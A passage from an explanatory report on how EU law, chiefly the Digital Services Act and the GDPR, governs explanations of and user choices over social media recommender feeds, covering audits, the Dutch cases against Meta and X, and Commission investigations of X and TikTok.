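Article 38 does not require platforms to make the version of the feed that isn't based on profiling the default. But the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, has advised platforms to present the two options equally.

The option is also limited in practice because, as the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues suggests, people who switch to a chronological feed still follow the accounts they found through earlier profiling.

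### What the text leaves out

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires only a general notice, so a user cannot invoke it to ask why a particular post appeared. It does not require platforms to publish numerical weights, source code, trained models, experiment results or measurements of what people see. The DSA is stricter about advertising. Article 26 requires platforms to make information about the main targeting parameters accessible from each advertisement, but the DSA gives users no equivalent right to information about individual posts.

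Platforms also do not have to announce every change to their ranking. Article 14 requires them to inform users of significant changes to their terms and conditions, which would presumably include a new list of main parameters. But a platform may change the weights of those parameters without announcing it, as long as the description remains accurate. Article 27 therefore does not give outside researchers a dated record of ranking changes, which would help them study a feed.

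The DSA gives users less detailed information than it gives anyone else. Other parts of the act let regulators and approved researchers request more, and they require annual audits of the largest platforms.

### Two earlier laws

EU lawmakers took much of the language of Article 27 from the Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019, which protects firms that reach consumers through services such as online marketplaces and app stores. The regulation can also cover social media that businesses use in the same way. Since July 2020, its Article 5 has required these services to state in their terms the main parameters that determine ranking and the reasons for their relative importance.

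Article 5 is more specific than Article 27 in some respects. Platforms must give businesses an adequate understanding of whether and how the ranking takes account of the characteristics of what they sell. If businesses can pay to rank higher, the platform must describe how. Article 5 also covers search engines, which Freshfields notes do not have to provide the description in Article 27. But it expressly excuses companies from disclosing their algorithms, or information that would let someone deceive consumers by manipulating the results. The European Commission's 2020 guidelines on Article 5 nonetheless asked companies to do more than list parameters.

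Germany's Interstate Media Treaty, an agreement among the 16 federal states, goes further. Since November 2020, Section 93 has applied to services that select and present other people's journalism and have more than a million monthly users in Germany. These services must publish the central criteria by which they select and present content "and their weighting" ("und ihre Gewichtung"), and explain in understandable language how their algorithms work. They must also make changes to the criteria visible without delay.

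| | Platform-to-Business Regulation, Article 5 | Interstate Media Treaty, section 93 | DSA, Article 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Fairness to businesses | Diversity of opinion | Informing users and giving them control |
| What to describe | Main parameters | Central criteria | Main parameters |
| Relative importance | Reasons for it | Weighting of the criteria | Reasons for it |
| Changes | Usually 15 days' notice of new terms, under Article 3 | Must show changes to the criteria without delay | Must tell users of significant changes to the terms, under Article 14 |

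The 2020 German treaty has not solved the problem of secret weights. Its term "weighting" can mean a rough order as well as a number, and Meta's notice for Instagram gives no weights. Germany may also be unable to enforce the treaty against platforms based elsewhere in the EU. In *Google Ireland* (2023), a case about an Austrian law, the EU's Court of Justice held that a member state cannot impose general duties of this type on online services established in another member state. Meta, Google and TikTok all have their EU headquarters in Ireland. The treaty therefore matters mainly as evidence that lawmakers could have chosen stronger words for Article 27.

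The Platform-to-Business Regulation may soon be largely repealed. Rijo's *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes the repeal as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package amending many digital laws at once that the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025. The reason, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, is that the DSA has made some of the regulation's provisions redundant.

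The repeal has not passed. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) reports that national governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026. Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027. Parliament and the governments must then negotiate a final text. The business regulation is unlikely to delay them, since a Council note on the proposal (2026) had already recorded substantial convergence on it among governments by June. But repeal would also affect the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the biggest platforms, which borrows definitions from the regulation. Göhsl argues in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus* (2026) that lawmakers would have to amend that act too.

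The repeal would change fairly little for social media feeds, because Article 27 protects everyone who uses a platform, including businesses. Search engines would lose more of their duty to explain rankings, since Article 27 does not replace it.

### What the platforms publish

Meta explains its ranking in "system cards", public notices that each cover one system. The Instagram notice described earlier lists ten predictions, which gives readers a good deal of information about the criteria, the first thing paragraph 2 requires.

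The notice does much less to explain their relative importance. The stated aim, to show what people will find "most valuable and relevant", explains why posts are ranked at all, but not why a predicted share should count for more than a predicted like, or whether it does. On a plain reading of Article 27, the notice does not meet the second requirement.

A platform can explain the relative importance of its signals without giving numbers. In a 2020 post, *How TikTok recommends videos #ForYou*, TikTok explained that watching a longer video to the end counts for more than whether the viewer and the creator are in the same country, because it is a stronger sign of interest. This explanation covers only two signals, but it ranks them and gives a reason. Meta could write a similar sentence about each of its ten predictions without publishing its formula.

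A detailed explanation can still be wrong. TikTok has also shown users reasons for individual videos, which the DSA does not require. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34 per cent of the videos it showed to test accounts that had never commented on anything. The researchers could detect the error because they controlled the accounts and knew their full history. They could not have used that history to check a general statement that comments affect ranking.

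Checks on platforms' notices should include whether the notice exists at all. In *User Empowerment in the Digital Services Act*, Fabbri (2026) found that Facebook's system card for notifications, which should have listed the main parameters, appeared blank until an update on 24 March 2025.

### How auditors tested the options

The DSA requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. Solarova and colleagues examined the first public audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which covered August 2023 to June 2024. They compared how the auditors tested the controls in Articles 27(3) and 38, along with rules on advertising and children. The accounting firm EY audited the first three platforms and KPMG audited TikTok.

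The auditors interpreted the same duty in different ways. At YouTube, EY reported comparing recommendations before and after it changed the settings, and concluded that the user's choices influenced the system. At Facebook and Instagram, it checked that a control existed and was easy to reach. The two Meta reports had nearly identical methods and conclusions, although the apps differ in who uses them and how.

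KPMG was more candid about TikTok. It could not determine whether the options had changed the recommendations properly throughout the period, because it "could not obtain sufficient evidence to assess all the changes". TikTok received a negative conclusion where KPMG admitted such limits, while other platforms received positive ones even though their auditors faced comparable difficulties. Solarova and colleagues suspect that the system rewards auditors' confidence more than their evidence. If they are right, a positive conclusion may depend more on the auditor than on how the platform's feed works.

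The study identifies several missing tests. YouTube's auditors did not report how much a user's choice altered the recommendations, so a tiny change and a complete one would both count as "influence". None of the audits could establish whether the options without profiling stopped profiling or only used less data while still targeting people by their behaviour. A check on one day also reveals little about a system that the company retrains and redesigns all year.

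These gaps partly reflect the auditors' training. The firms followed a general assurance standard whose methods come from financial auditing: inspecting documents, interviewing staff, watching a procedure and repeating it. An accountant who confirms that a payment needs two signatures can reasonably expect the rule to work the same way next month, but a recommender system may behave differently by then even if nobody has changed its settings.

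Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors also run simulated accounts and observe what the system shows them. To test Article 38, for example, an auditor could create two accounts that follow the same people, have one watch only football and the other only cookery, and then switch both to the option without profiling. If the first account's feed still showed more football and the second's more cookery, the platform would need to explain why. Auditors would need to repeat the test with many accounts, since feeds also vary by chance and over time.

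The researchers saw only the public versions of four reports. The confidential annexes may describe better tests, and later audits may have improved. However, Fabbri reached a compatible conclusion from the audit and risk reports of Instagram, TikTok and YouTube: the platforms offered little substantive interpretation of the rules and converged on minimal compliance.

Solarova and colleagues focused on the controls, so their study does not establish whether platforms describe the main parameters accurately. An auditor would have to compare each published criterion with the ranking system itself to check this. It would be hard to find errors in the Instagram notice this way, because it contains so few claims about what matters most in the ranking.

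### The Dutch case against Meta

The first court ruling on these articles came from the Netherlands. In April 2025, Bits of Freedom, a digital rights organisation, joined other groups in complaining to the Irish regulator about Meta. After talks with Meta failed, it asked the District Court of Amsterdam for an urgent order ahead of the Dutch parliamentary election on 29 October.

Facebook and Instagram offered feeds without profiling, but they were hard to find. If a user chose a chronological feed, the app switched back to the profiled feed when the user reopened the app or moved to another section of it.

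The court ruled against Meta on 2 October 2025. It held that letting people choose again whenever they liked did not satisfy Article 27(3), even though the article does not state that a user's choice must persist. The court reasoned that choosing the other feed takes a deliberate act, and that a user who opens the Reels section has not deliberately undone that choice. Fabbri's *Ineffective by design* quotes the court's finding that having to choose "again and again" causes "choice fatigue". On that ground the court also found a breach of Article 25, which bans manipulative interface designs, often called dark patterns.

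The court's reading seems correct, because a right to select an option would be of little use if the platform could cancel the selection a few minutes later.

The court ordered Meta to preserve a user's choice across sections and sessions, and to make the option directly accessible where the court had found it too hard to reach, such as on the Facebook homepage and in the Reels sections of both platforms. Meta had two weeks to comply or face a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. The order protected only users in the Netherlands.

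Meta appealed, and the appeal court suspended the order until 31 December 2025, so users did not have the new controls for the election that had made the case urgent. Meta introduced them on 6 January 2026 for all but about 4 per cent of users, who had to wait until mid-March while it fixed technical faults.

By the time of the judgment on 10 March 2026, Meta had withdrawn its grounds of appeal against the finding that it had breached the DSA. According to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026), the company still disagreed with that finding but planned to contest it in full proceedings. The remaining issues were whether the matter was urgent, particularly once the election had passed, and whether two weeks had been long enough.

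The court held that such claims are inherently urgent because they aim to stop a continuing breach and protect users' freedom to gather information. It treated that freedom as part of freedom of expression, and so used free speech as a reason to regulate feeds. Meta no longer had an interest in a ruling on the two-week deadline, because the deadline had already been suspended as unrealistic.

The court did not side with Bits of Freedom on every point. Bits of Freedom argued that the small "v" beside Instagram's "For You" label did not show users clearly enough that other feeds existed, but the court considered the symbol a familiar sign for a drop-down menu. The court also declined to consider a complaint that people who chose the chronological feed lost essential functions of the app, because Bits of Freedom had not connected any claim to it. This leaves open whether Article 38 allows a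 platform to discourage people from using the alternative feed by making it worse.

The court doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, while Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. At €100,000 a day, Meta would have reached the old limit after 50 days and will reach the new one after 100.

Bits of Freedom announced on 21 May 2026 that Meta had taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. The Supreme Court will check whether the lower courts applied the law correctly, but it will not reassess the facts. It had yet to rule when Fabbri analysed the case, in July 2026 or later. The finding that Meta broke the DSA therefore stands for now, but it comes from urgent proceedings, and Meta can still challenge it in full proceedings.

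Meta complains more broadly that the Commission and European regulators should decide these questions, not national courts. Fabbri considers this legally unsound because private claims are one way to enforce the DSA. But Meta has identified a real problem, since the Commission has not published an interpretation of Article 27(3) with specific design advice, and courts in 27 countries could each develop their own.

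### The Irish investigations

An Irish decision would matter more widely, because Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, supervises Meta for the whole EU alongside the Commission. On 5 May 2026, the regulator opened separate investigations of Facebook and Instagram after reviewing complaints and the platforms themselves. According to its announcement, *Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram* (2026), it is examining whether users can easily select and change their preferred recommender system, and whether the interface manipulates them away from the option that doesn't use profiling.

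These are close to the questions the Amsterdam court answered, and they too concern choice more than explanation. The announcement mentions Article 27 as a whole but singles out paragraph 3. Regulators and campaigners probably find it easier to prove that a button is missing than that a platform's explanation is inadequate.

The regulator can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its turnover. Carolan (2026), in *Ireland Moves Deeper into DSA Oversight with New Meta Dark Patterns Probe*, calculates that a fine on Meta could reach $12 billion per violation, compared with a maximum of €10 million in the Dutch case. She suggests the investigations could take two to three years, since the first DSA penalty, against X, came about 24 months after the Commission began its assessment. Meta could then appeal in the Irish courts.

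In July 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not properly assessed the risks of addictive design, including highly personalised recommendations. Because the case concerns Meta's duty to manage risks, it may not settle how a feed option not based on profiling should work.

### Whether anyone reads the notices

In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that laws requiring companies to inform consumers usually fail. Most people don't read the information, and many who do lack the background to use it. Shortening a notice helps only a little, because people receive too many notices from banks, websites and doctors to study them all. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think people generally want advice instead. Lawmakers keep passing disclosure laws because they seem cheap and provoke little opposition.

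Article 27 is open to this objection because its first line puts the explanation in the terms and conditions. *Behind the Feed* (Guo and Wei, 2026) shows how far explanations can be from the posts they concern. Guo and Wei searched the mobile apps of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, X and LinkedIn for anything that explained a platform's decisions or let users respond to them, and recorded 210 examples. Reaching the first useful screen typically took two steps through a post's menu, four through the settings and five through a documentation page.

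| | Recommendations and ranking | Advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Examples found | 114 | 67 |
| Visible beside the content | 9% | 36% |
| Linked to a history, log or public archive | 7% | 25% |

Advertising did better on both measures, which Guo and Wei partly attribute to its more established disclosure systems. This suggests, but does not prove, that rules like Article 26, which attach the explanation to the item itself, can bring information closer to users, because companies also label advertisements for other reasons. The counts are snapshots of apps that vary by region and device, and they don't measure whether anyone understood what was on the screen.

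Older research with users is more hopeful. *This is Transparency to Me* (Luria, 2022) reports a study of 30 casual social media users for the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit. In individual sessions, participants first described what they would want to know about recommendations, then returned to comment on sketches based on their ideas.

They wanted to know what data a company collected, inferred or obtained from others, and whether they could change how the system used it. They cared more about why they saw something than about what the system had filtered out. They asked for specific examples and objected to general phrases such as "to improve user experiences". Meta's phrase "most valuable and relevant" is general in much the same way. They liked reports that were visual and personal, and that let them experiment with the system.

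The study dates from before the DSA applied, and Luria presents it as design research, not as a test of a hypothesis. Its thirty participants had agreed to discuss recommendation reports, so they were probably more interested in them than the average user. The study therefore does not refute Ben-Shahar and Schneider, but it does show that people can say what they would find useful, and that very little of it resembles a clause in the terms and conditions.

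Journalists, consumer groups and regulators also read general notices. They can compare a notice with what the platform does and publicise any discrepancy, which may help millions of people who never open the notice. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's objection has much less force against this use. But these readers need claims specific enough to test, such as a statement that watching a video to the end counts for more than liking it, rather than a promise of relevant content.

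The objection is also weaker against the controls in Articles 27(3) and 38, because a user can press a button marked "Latest" without reading anything. About a quarter of Gauthier and colleagues' participants had already chosen X's chronological feed, which suggests that a sizeable minority will use such an option when it is easy to reach, although the participants were not a random sample of X's users. Meta could now learn more by comparing its Dutch users, who can make a lasting choice, with those elsewhere in the EU, who may have to keep repeating theirs, to see how many in each group still use the chronological feed after a month.

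## A user's right to an explanation under data protection law

A photographer with 5,000 followers might ask a platform how its feed works and why it showed her post to so few people. A general notice like the one Article 27 of the DSA requires can explain how the feed works. She would need an individual explanation to learn why few people saw her post, because the cause could be a label on her account, a change in her followers' habits or a mistake.

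The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over data about themselves, sometimes including a right to an individual explanation. Whether that right covers a feed depends mainly on whether ranking a post counts as a "decision" about somebody.

### Articles 15 and 22

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The regulation's example is software that refuses an online credit application with no human involved. A company may make such decisions if it needs them for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them or if the person has explicitly consented. Where it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person state their view, contest the decision and have a human look at it.

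Article 15 lets people ask what personal data a company holds about them and obtain a copy. Where the company makes automated decisions covered by Article 22, Article 15(1)(h) also gives them a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the expected consequences.

The right to a copy is much broader than the right to the logic, since it doesn't depend on any decision. In *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG en het beroep op gerechtvaardigde belangen*, an expert opinion for a Dutch court, Irion, Leerssen and Metikoš (2025) explain that it covers activity logs and data a company has inferred, including the results of algorithms. A viewer can therefore ask for the interests a platform has inferred about her, and probably for any stored predictions of what she would do with a post. To learn how the platform combined those predictions into a ranking, she needs the right to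 the logic in Article 15(1)(h).

### The dispute over whether the right exists

Scholars argued for years about whether Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to an explanation of a particular decision. In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that people could learn how a system works in general, but not why it had reached a result in their case. The GDPR mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" only in recital 71, which is part of the non-binding preamble. Article 22 lists the safeguards a company must provide, and an explanation is not among them. The phrase about "logic" also appears in Articles 13 and 14, which concern information a company gives when it collects data, usually before it has decided anything.

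Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*. They argued that information is "meaningful" only if it is useful to the recipient, and that it must at least let that person exercise their other rights under the GDPR. Someone who doesn't know why a company refused them can hardly contest the refusal. They also doubted that a general explanation can be separated from a specific one, because a person who knows the rule and their own data can often work out the result.

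### The standard in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

The EU's Court of Justice largely sided with Selbst and Powles in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. When she asked why, the agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score showing very good credit standing.

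An Austrian court ruled that this was not enough, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already complied. CK sued again. An expert appointed by the second court thought she should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value she had been given for each factor and the ranges of data that earned the same value. To let her check this, the expert also wanted the agency to supply a list of scores calculated under the same rule during the six months before and after hers.

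The Court of Justice settled the main dispute of 2017 by holding that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. It used recital 71 to interpret the article and reasoned that people cannot contest a decision they do not understand.

The explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data the company used and how. It must also be concise and intelligible, so a company cannot comply just by handing over "a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm", or by describing every step in detail. A platform that sent the photographer its complete table of weights would not have explained why few people saw her post.

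Irion and colleagues take this to mean that Article 15 does not cover the formula itself. The judgment is a little narrower. It holds that a formula is not sufficient and that a company need not necessarily disclose its full algorithm, which leaves room for a simple formula where that would be the clearest explanation.

The Court suggested that a credit agency might instead tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. Wachter and Mittelstadt, with Chris Russell, had already proposed that companies could offer such explanations voluntarily. The idea suits feeds well. In the earlier example, post B beat post A by 0.19 to 0.15 when a reply was worth 5. If the viewer's predicted chance of replying to B had been 0.02 instead of 0.03, B would have scored 0.14 and come second. She would find an explanation based on her own behaviour more useful: "If you had not replied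 to this author three times last month, this post would have been lower." The platform could check this by removing those replies from her data and running the ranking again.

A user may have trouble finding out whether an explanation is true. CK happened to have two contradictory results, and the Court required the agency to explain the discrepancy. But the Court did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum that everyone must receive. If a company objects that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also held that the GDPR does not allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

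### Whether ranking a post is a decision

CK's case was about a refused contract, so the Court did not have to consider anything like a feed. It had already read "decision" broadly in *SCHUFA* (2023), another credit case. The law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* that a score is itself a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when it makes, carries out or ends a contract with the person. Software that orders posts without human involvement could plausibly meet the "solely automated" condition too, but the requirement of a significant effect is harder to meet.

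The European Data Protection Board says it "cannot be excluded" that showing someone specific content through a recommender system is a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, "notably" when it can have serious consequences for individuals. The Board takes this position in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR*, which it published in draft in 2025 and adopted in final form on 17 September 2026. The guidelines do not bind courts, though national authorities are likely to follow them.

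The caution is justified on practical grounds. If every placement of every post were an Article 22 decision, a platform would need one of the three justifications for each and would usually have to offer human review, which would be impossible for millions of placements a second. Courts will probably look for a way to separate the few rankings that seriously affect someone from the rest, and the result may well differ for viewers and posters.

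A viewer has the weaker claim in most cases. Older guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities treat an effect as significant if it can seriously affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, lasts a long time, or leads to exclusion or discrimination. One misplaced cookery video does not meet this test. A feed that shows a depressed teenager self-harm videos every night for months might meet it, but the harm comes from thousands of placements together, and Article 22 refers to "a decision", in the singular. The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues gives a viewer limited help, because an average shift in opinion does not prove a significant effect on any one person.

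The author of a post can point to a loss, such as customers or work, more easily than a viewer can, but there may be no single decision about the author to explain. Suppose the software considers a photographer's post for 10,000 people. It drops the post for 6,000 of them in the early selection, ranks it too low to be seen by 3,700, and shows it to 300. Most of these 10,000 calculations depend on what each viewer has done before, and the photographer has no right to the viewers' data. The platform could still give her the three totals without exposing anyone, but it is unclear whether Article 15 of the GDPR would oblige it to compile them.

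A user's claim to an explanation is much stronger if the platform has restricted her account or given it a poor reputation score, because either is a single measure that targets her and applies to everyone who might see her posts.

Metikoš (2023) reports in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that scholars also disagree about whether people must show that a decision falls under Article 22 to get an explanation. Article 15(1)(h) requires companies to provide information about the logic involved "at least in those cases", which could imply that they sometimes have to provide it in other cases too. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* did not resolve this, because the decision in that case fell under Article 22. If courts adopt the broader reading, users could request an explanation of ordinary feed ranking without showing that it significantly affects them.

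The Board's guidelines may help viewers more through their advice on the DSA's feed options. The Board says platforms should present the options equally, avoid nudging people towards the profiled one, and honour their choice. It adds that platforms should stop collecting and processing personal data to profile a user while the option without profiling is active. Otherwise a platform could show someone a chronological feed while still building the profile it would use when they switched back. The platforms' auditors had not established whether profiling stopped, and this advice gives them a specific practice to look for.

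### Mekić v X

The clearest test of these rights on a social network began on 11 October 2023, when Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher who studies automated decision-making, shared on X a news article that criticised EU plans to scan private messages for images of child abuse. X's detection system flagged the post, whose text included the Dutch word for child pornography, and X temporarily kept his account and posts out of search results. X did not tell him about the restriction, a practice often called shadow banning, and he learned of it from people who could not find him.

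He asked X for his data and for the logic behind the restriction. X lifted the restriction on 16 October after a further review found it unjustified, again without telling him. In November it answered his request by referring him to parts of its privacy policy. It did not identify the post responsible until January 2024, after he had gone to court.

The Amsterdam District Court ruled for Mekić against X on 4 July 2024 (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2024). X argued that the restriction of his account was not an automated decision because people had set the system's parameters. The court rejected this argument because no person had been involved in restricting the account. By the same reasoning, a platform could not avoid Article 22 of the GDPR merely because its engineers had chosen the ranking weights.

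The court also found a significant effect, for two reasons. Mekić used the account to promote himself professionally, so losing reach affected his work. A report to the American child-protection body NCMEC could also have caused him trouble with the US authorities and kept him out of the country. The second reason is rather weak on the facts, because the same ruling found insufficient evidence that X had reported him or that it made such reports automatically. It is also hard to extend to ordinary demotions, so an author whose posts merely rank low would have to rely on the first.

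X had to disclose the factors it had considered, in enough detail for Mekić to understand the reasons and contest them. It also had to give him information about any reputation scores and labels, and the contents of Guano, an internal system that records every action taken on an account. The court noted that he had not asked for the algorithm and had no right to it. It refused his request for information about a blacklist, because nothing showed that he was on one. X had a month to comply, after which it would owe a penalty of €4,000 a day.

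According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, X supplied some of the information in August 2024. The company blacked out large parts of the Guano records and appealed. Mekić had received only about 10 per cent of his data by the appeal ruling on 14 April 2026, according to MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026).

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal read the unredacted records and considered X's objections one by one, much as the Court of Justice had prescribed. ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) reports that X could not explain why showing one user the labels on his own account, such as "not suitable for work", would help people evade moderation, and that its objections about spam filters and advertising also failed. X could withhold employees' names. Mekić would get the dates of automated actions but not the exact times, because the system's reaction speed might be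 useful to people who run bots.

The Dutch state secretary for justice, Claudia van Bruggen, described the ruling as an application of Article 15 rather than a new interpretation of it in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak* (2026), her answers to members of parliament. She accepted, however, that companies can refuse access only in exceptional circumstances. A court in Ghent has also ruled against Meta over a shadow ban. BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices* reports that Meta had failed to tell the user about the automated decision, the logic behind it and its expected consequences.

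Users in this position have a second route to an explanation. Golunova (2024) explains in *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA* that on 5 July 2024 the Amsterdam court held, in a separate case, that X had also violated the DSA. Article 17 of that act requires platforms to give users specific reasons when they restrict the visibility of a post. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, believes this was the first ruling to apply Article 17 to shadow banning. The user does not have to ask for the reasons or prove a significant effect. But Article 17 covers only restrictions for illegal content or a breach of the platform's rules. It would not help the photographer if her post ranked low because the software predicted that few people would like it.

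### What one person's explanation leaves out

Mekić argued for two and a half years over the explanation for a restriction that lasted five days. Few users would persist that long, although the rulings should make later requests easier. Some of those with the most at stake cannot use the right because the GDPR protects only natural persons. A small charity generally cannot ask about its account, although a musician can ask about her own.

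A complete answer also describes only one case. Irion and colleagues argued that disclosing Mekić's Guano records was safe because they show the results of moderation and not its logic. For the same reason, the records reveal little about how X moderates everyone else. They show that the system wrongly flagged a post about child-protection policy, but not how often it makes that mistake. Estimating the error rate would require records from many accounts, including ones that X did not restrict.

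Individual explanations can be accurate for every user and still not reveal a pattern across users. X could truthfully tell each user that a post appeared because they had liked similar posts, but users who read only their own explanations would not discover the tilt towards conservative posts that Gauthier and colleagues measured.

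## What regulators and auditors can inspect

A regulator can look for patterns that explanations given to individual users don't reveal, because it can demand records about many users and documents that a company would not publish. Under the DSA, the main authorities with this access are the European Commission and the national regulator in the country where a platform has its EU headquarters. For Meta, TikTok and X, that regulator is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. The public can see only part of the information these authorities obtain on its behalf.

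### The powers in the Digital Services Act

Platforms make the first assessment of their own risks. Under Article 34, each very large online platform must assess the systemic risks its service creates every year. These are risks to society at large, such as illegal content, damage to elections and harm to people's mental health. The platform must consider how the design of its recommender system contributes to these risks, and must make a separate assessment before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. Article 35 then requires the platform to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks, which can include changing how it ranks content.

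The yearly independent audit under Article 37 checks whether the platform has met these and its other duties under the act. The auditor's conclusion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. The platform chooses and pays the auditing firm. To limit this conflict of interest, the act says that the fee cannot depend on the result, the same firm cannot do the audit for more than ten years in a row, and the firm cannot have sold the platform related services in the previous 12 months.

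Article 40(3), which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces in *Art. 40 DSA*, requires a platform to explain "the design, the logic, the functioning and the testing" of its recommender systems if the Commission or the national regulator asks. "Logic" presumably covers how much a predicted like adds to a post's score, and "testing" should cover experiments on users. *DSA Recital 96*, which is not binding, adds that the authorities may require data on how accurate these systems are.

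The Commission has other powers to check whether an explanation is true. Under Article 67 it can demand documents and data, and a platform that gives a false or misleading answer risks a fine of up to 1 per cent of its annual turnover. Article 69 lets inspectors enter a company's offices, copy its records and ask for explanations of its algorithms. Prighter's *Monitoring actions* (2025) explains that Article 72 lets the Commission order access to databases and algorithms and require a platform to preserve documents. Employees may also know of experiments that nobody outside the company would think to ask about. They can report harmful practices anonymously, including those involving recommender systems, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*.

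Article 42 determines how much of this material platforms must publish. They must release the audit report and their risk assessment within three months of receiving the audit report. They may first remove confidential information and anything that would weaken security or harm users, but they must send the authorities the complete versions and explain the cuts. Because platforms can wait for the audit before publishing, the first ones covered by the act did not publish their 2023 risk assessments until late 2024.

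| What the authorities can obtain | What the public can read |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment and mitigation measures (Articles 34 and 35) | An edited version |
| Audit report (Article 37) | An edited version, with the platform's response to the auditor's recommendations |
| Explanation of the recommender system (Article 40(3)) | Nothing by right |
| Internal documents, data and inspection records (Articles 67, 69 and 72) | Nothing by right, although the Commission must publish the main content of a final decision |

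The regulators' yearly overview adds nothing from the passages that platforms removed from their risk and audit reports. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), through which the Commission and national regulators work together, drew on the published versions of those reports from 23 platforms and two search engines. The Board also declined to judge whether any platform had complied, or to single out any measure as good practice.

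### The investigation of X

The Commission opened formal proceedings against X on 18 December 2023. On 17 January 2025 it took three steps to examine how X ranks content, according to EUbusiness's *EU expands probe into X under Digital Services Act*. It asked X to provide, by 15 February, internal documents on its recommender system and any recent changes to it. It ordered X to preserve documents about future changes until the end of the year. It also requested access to some of X's commercial APIs, which are technical connections to the site's content, to study moderation and how accounts go viral.

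The order to preserve documents lets the Commission ask for the dated record of ranking changes that outside researchers lack. In January 2026 the Commission extended the order to cover documents about Grok, X's built-in AI chatbot, until the end of 2026 (GDN Online, *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents*). Later that month it widened its investigation of the recommender system to include X's switch to Grok-based ranking (Gazette.ie, *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU*).

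The public does not know what the Commission learned from X's documents. The Commission fined X in December 2025 for breaches unrelated to ranking. In November 2026 its officials described a case against TikTok as their first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommendations, which implies that they had made no such finding against X in almost three years.

A second investigation, which the Commission announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), concerns sexualised images that people made with Grok and spread on X. It was still open in December 2026. The legal scholar Vergnolle (2026) found in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none of X's three published annual risk self-assessments mentions Grok as a possible risk. In one of them, X rated the spread of child sexual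 abuse material as low risk. A regulator that relied on these reports would have known little about the danger, so the powers to demand other documents are essential.

### What the Commission alleges about TikTok

The Commission has gone further with TikTok, but all its findings on the app's recommendations are preliminary. A preliminary finding is a formal accusation. The accused company can read the evidence and reply before the Commission decides whether the company broke the law and whether to fine it.

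On 6 February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive, citing features such as endless scrolling and "highly personalised" recommendations. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), it accuses TikTok of ignoring signs of compulsive use, such as how often people open the app and how long minors spend on it at night. The Commission had examined TikTok's risk reports and internal data, reviewed scientific research and interviewed experts on addiction.

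Its spokesperson added that 7 per cent of children aged 12 to 15 spend four to five hours a day on TikTok, according to *TikTok to challenge "categorically false" DSA addictive design findings* (2026). As the headline indicates, TikTok rejects the accusation. The figure shows heavy use, but not how much of it the ranking causes.

The preliminary findings of 6 November 2026 concern the ranking itself. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the Commission alleges that the more someone interacts with one kind of video, the more of it the feed recommends, which can trap people in "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness or body image. The Commission considers that TikTok neither assessed this risk adequately nor took effective measures against it. In the full press release, which Bot Mutiny quotes in *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), the Commission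 also alleges that the algorithm gives viewing time priority over a user's choice to see less of something.

Suppose a teenager presses "not interested" on several diet videos, and the system takes 0.10 off the score of the next diet video.

| | From predicted viewing time | From predicted likes | From "not interested" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diet video | 0.30 | 0.02 | −0.10 | 0.22 |
| Cookery video | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.15 |

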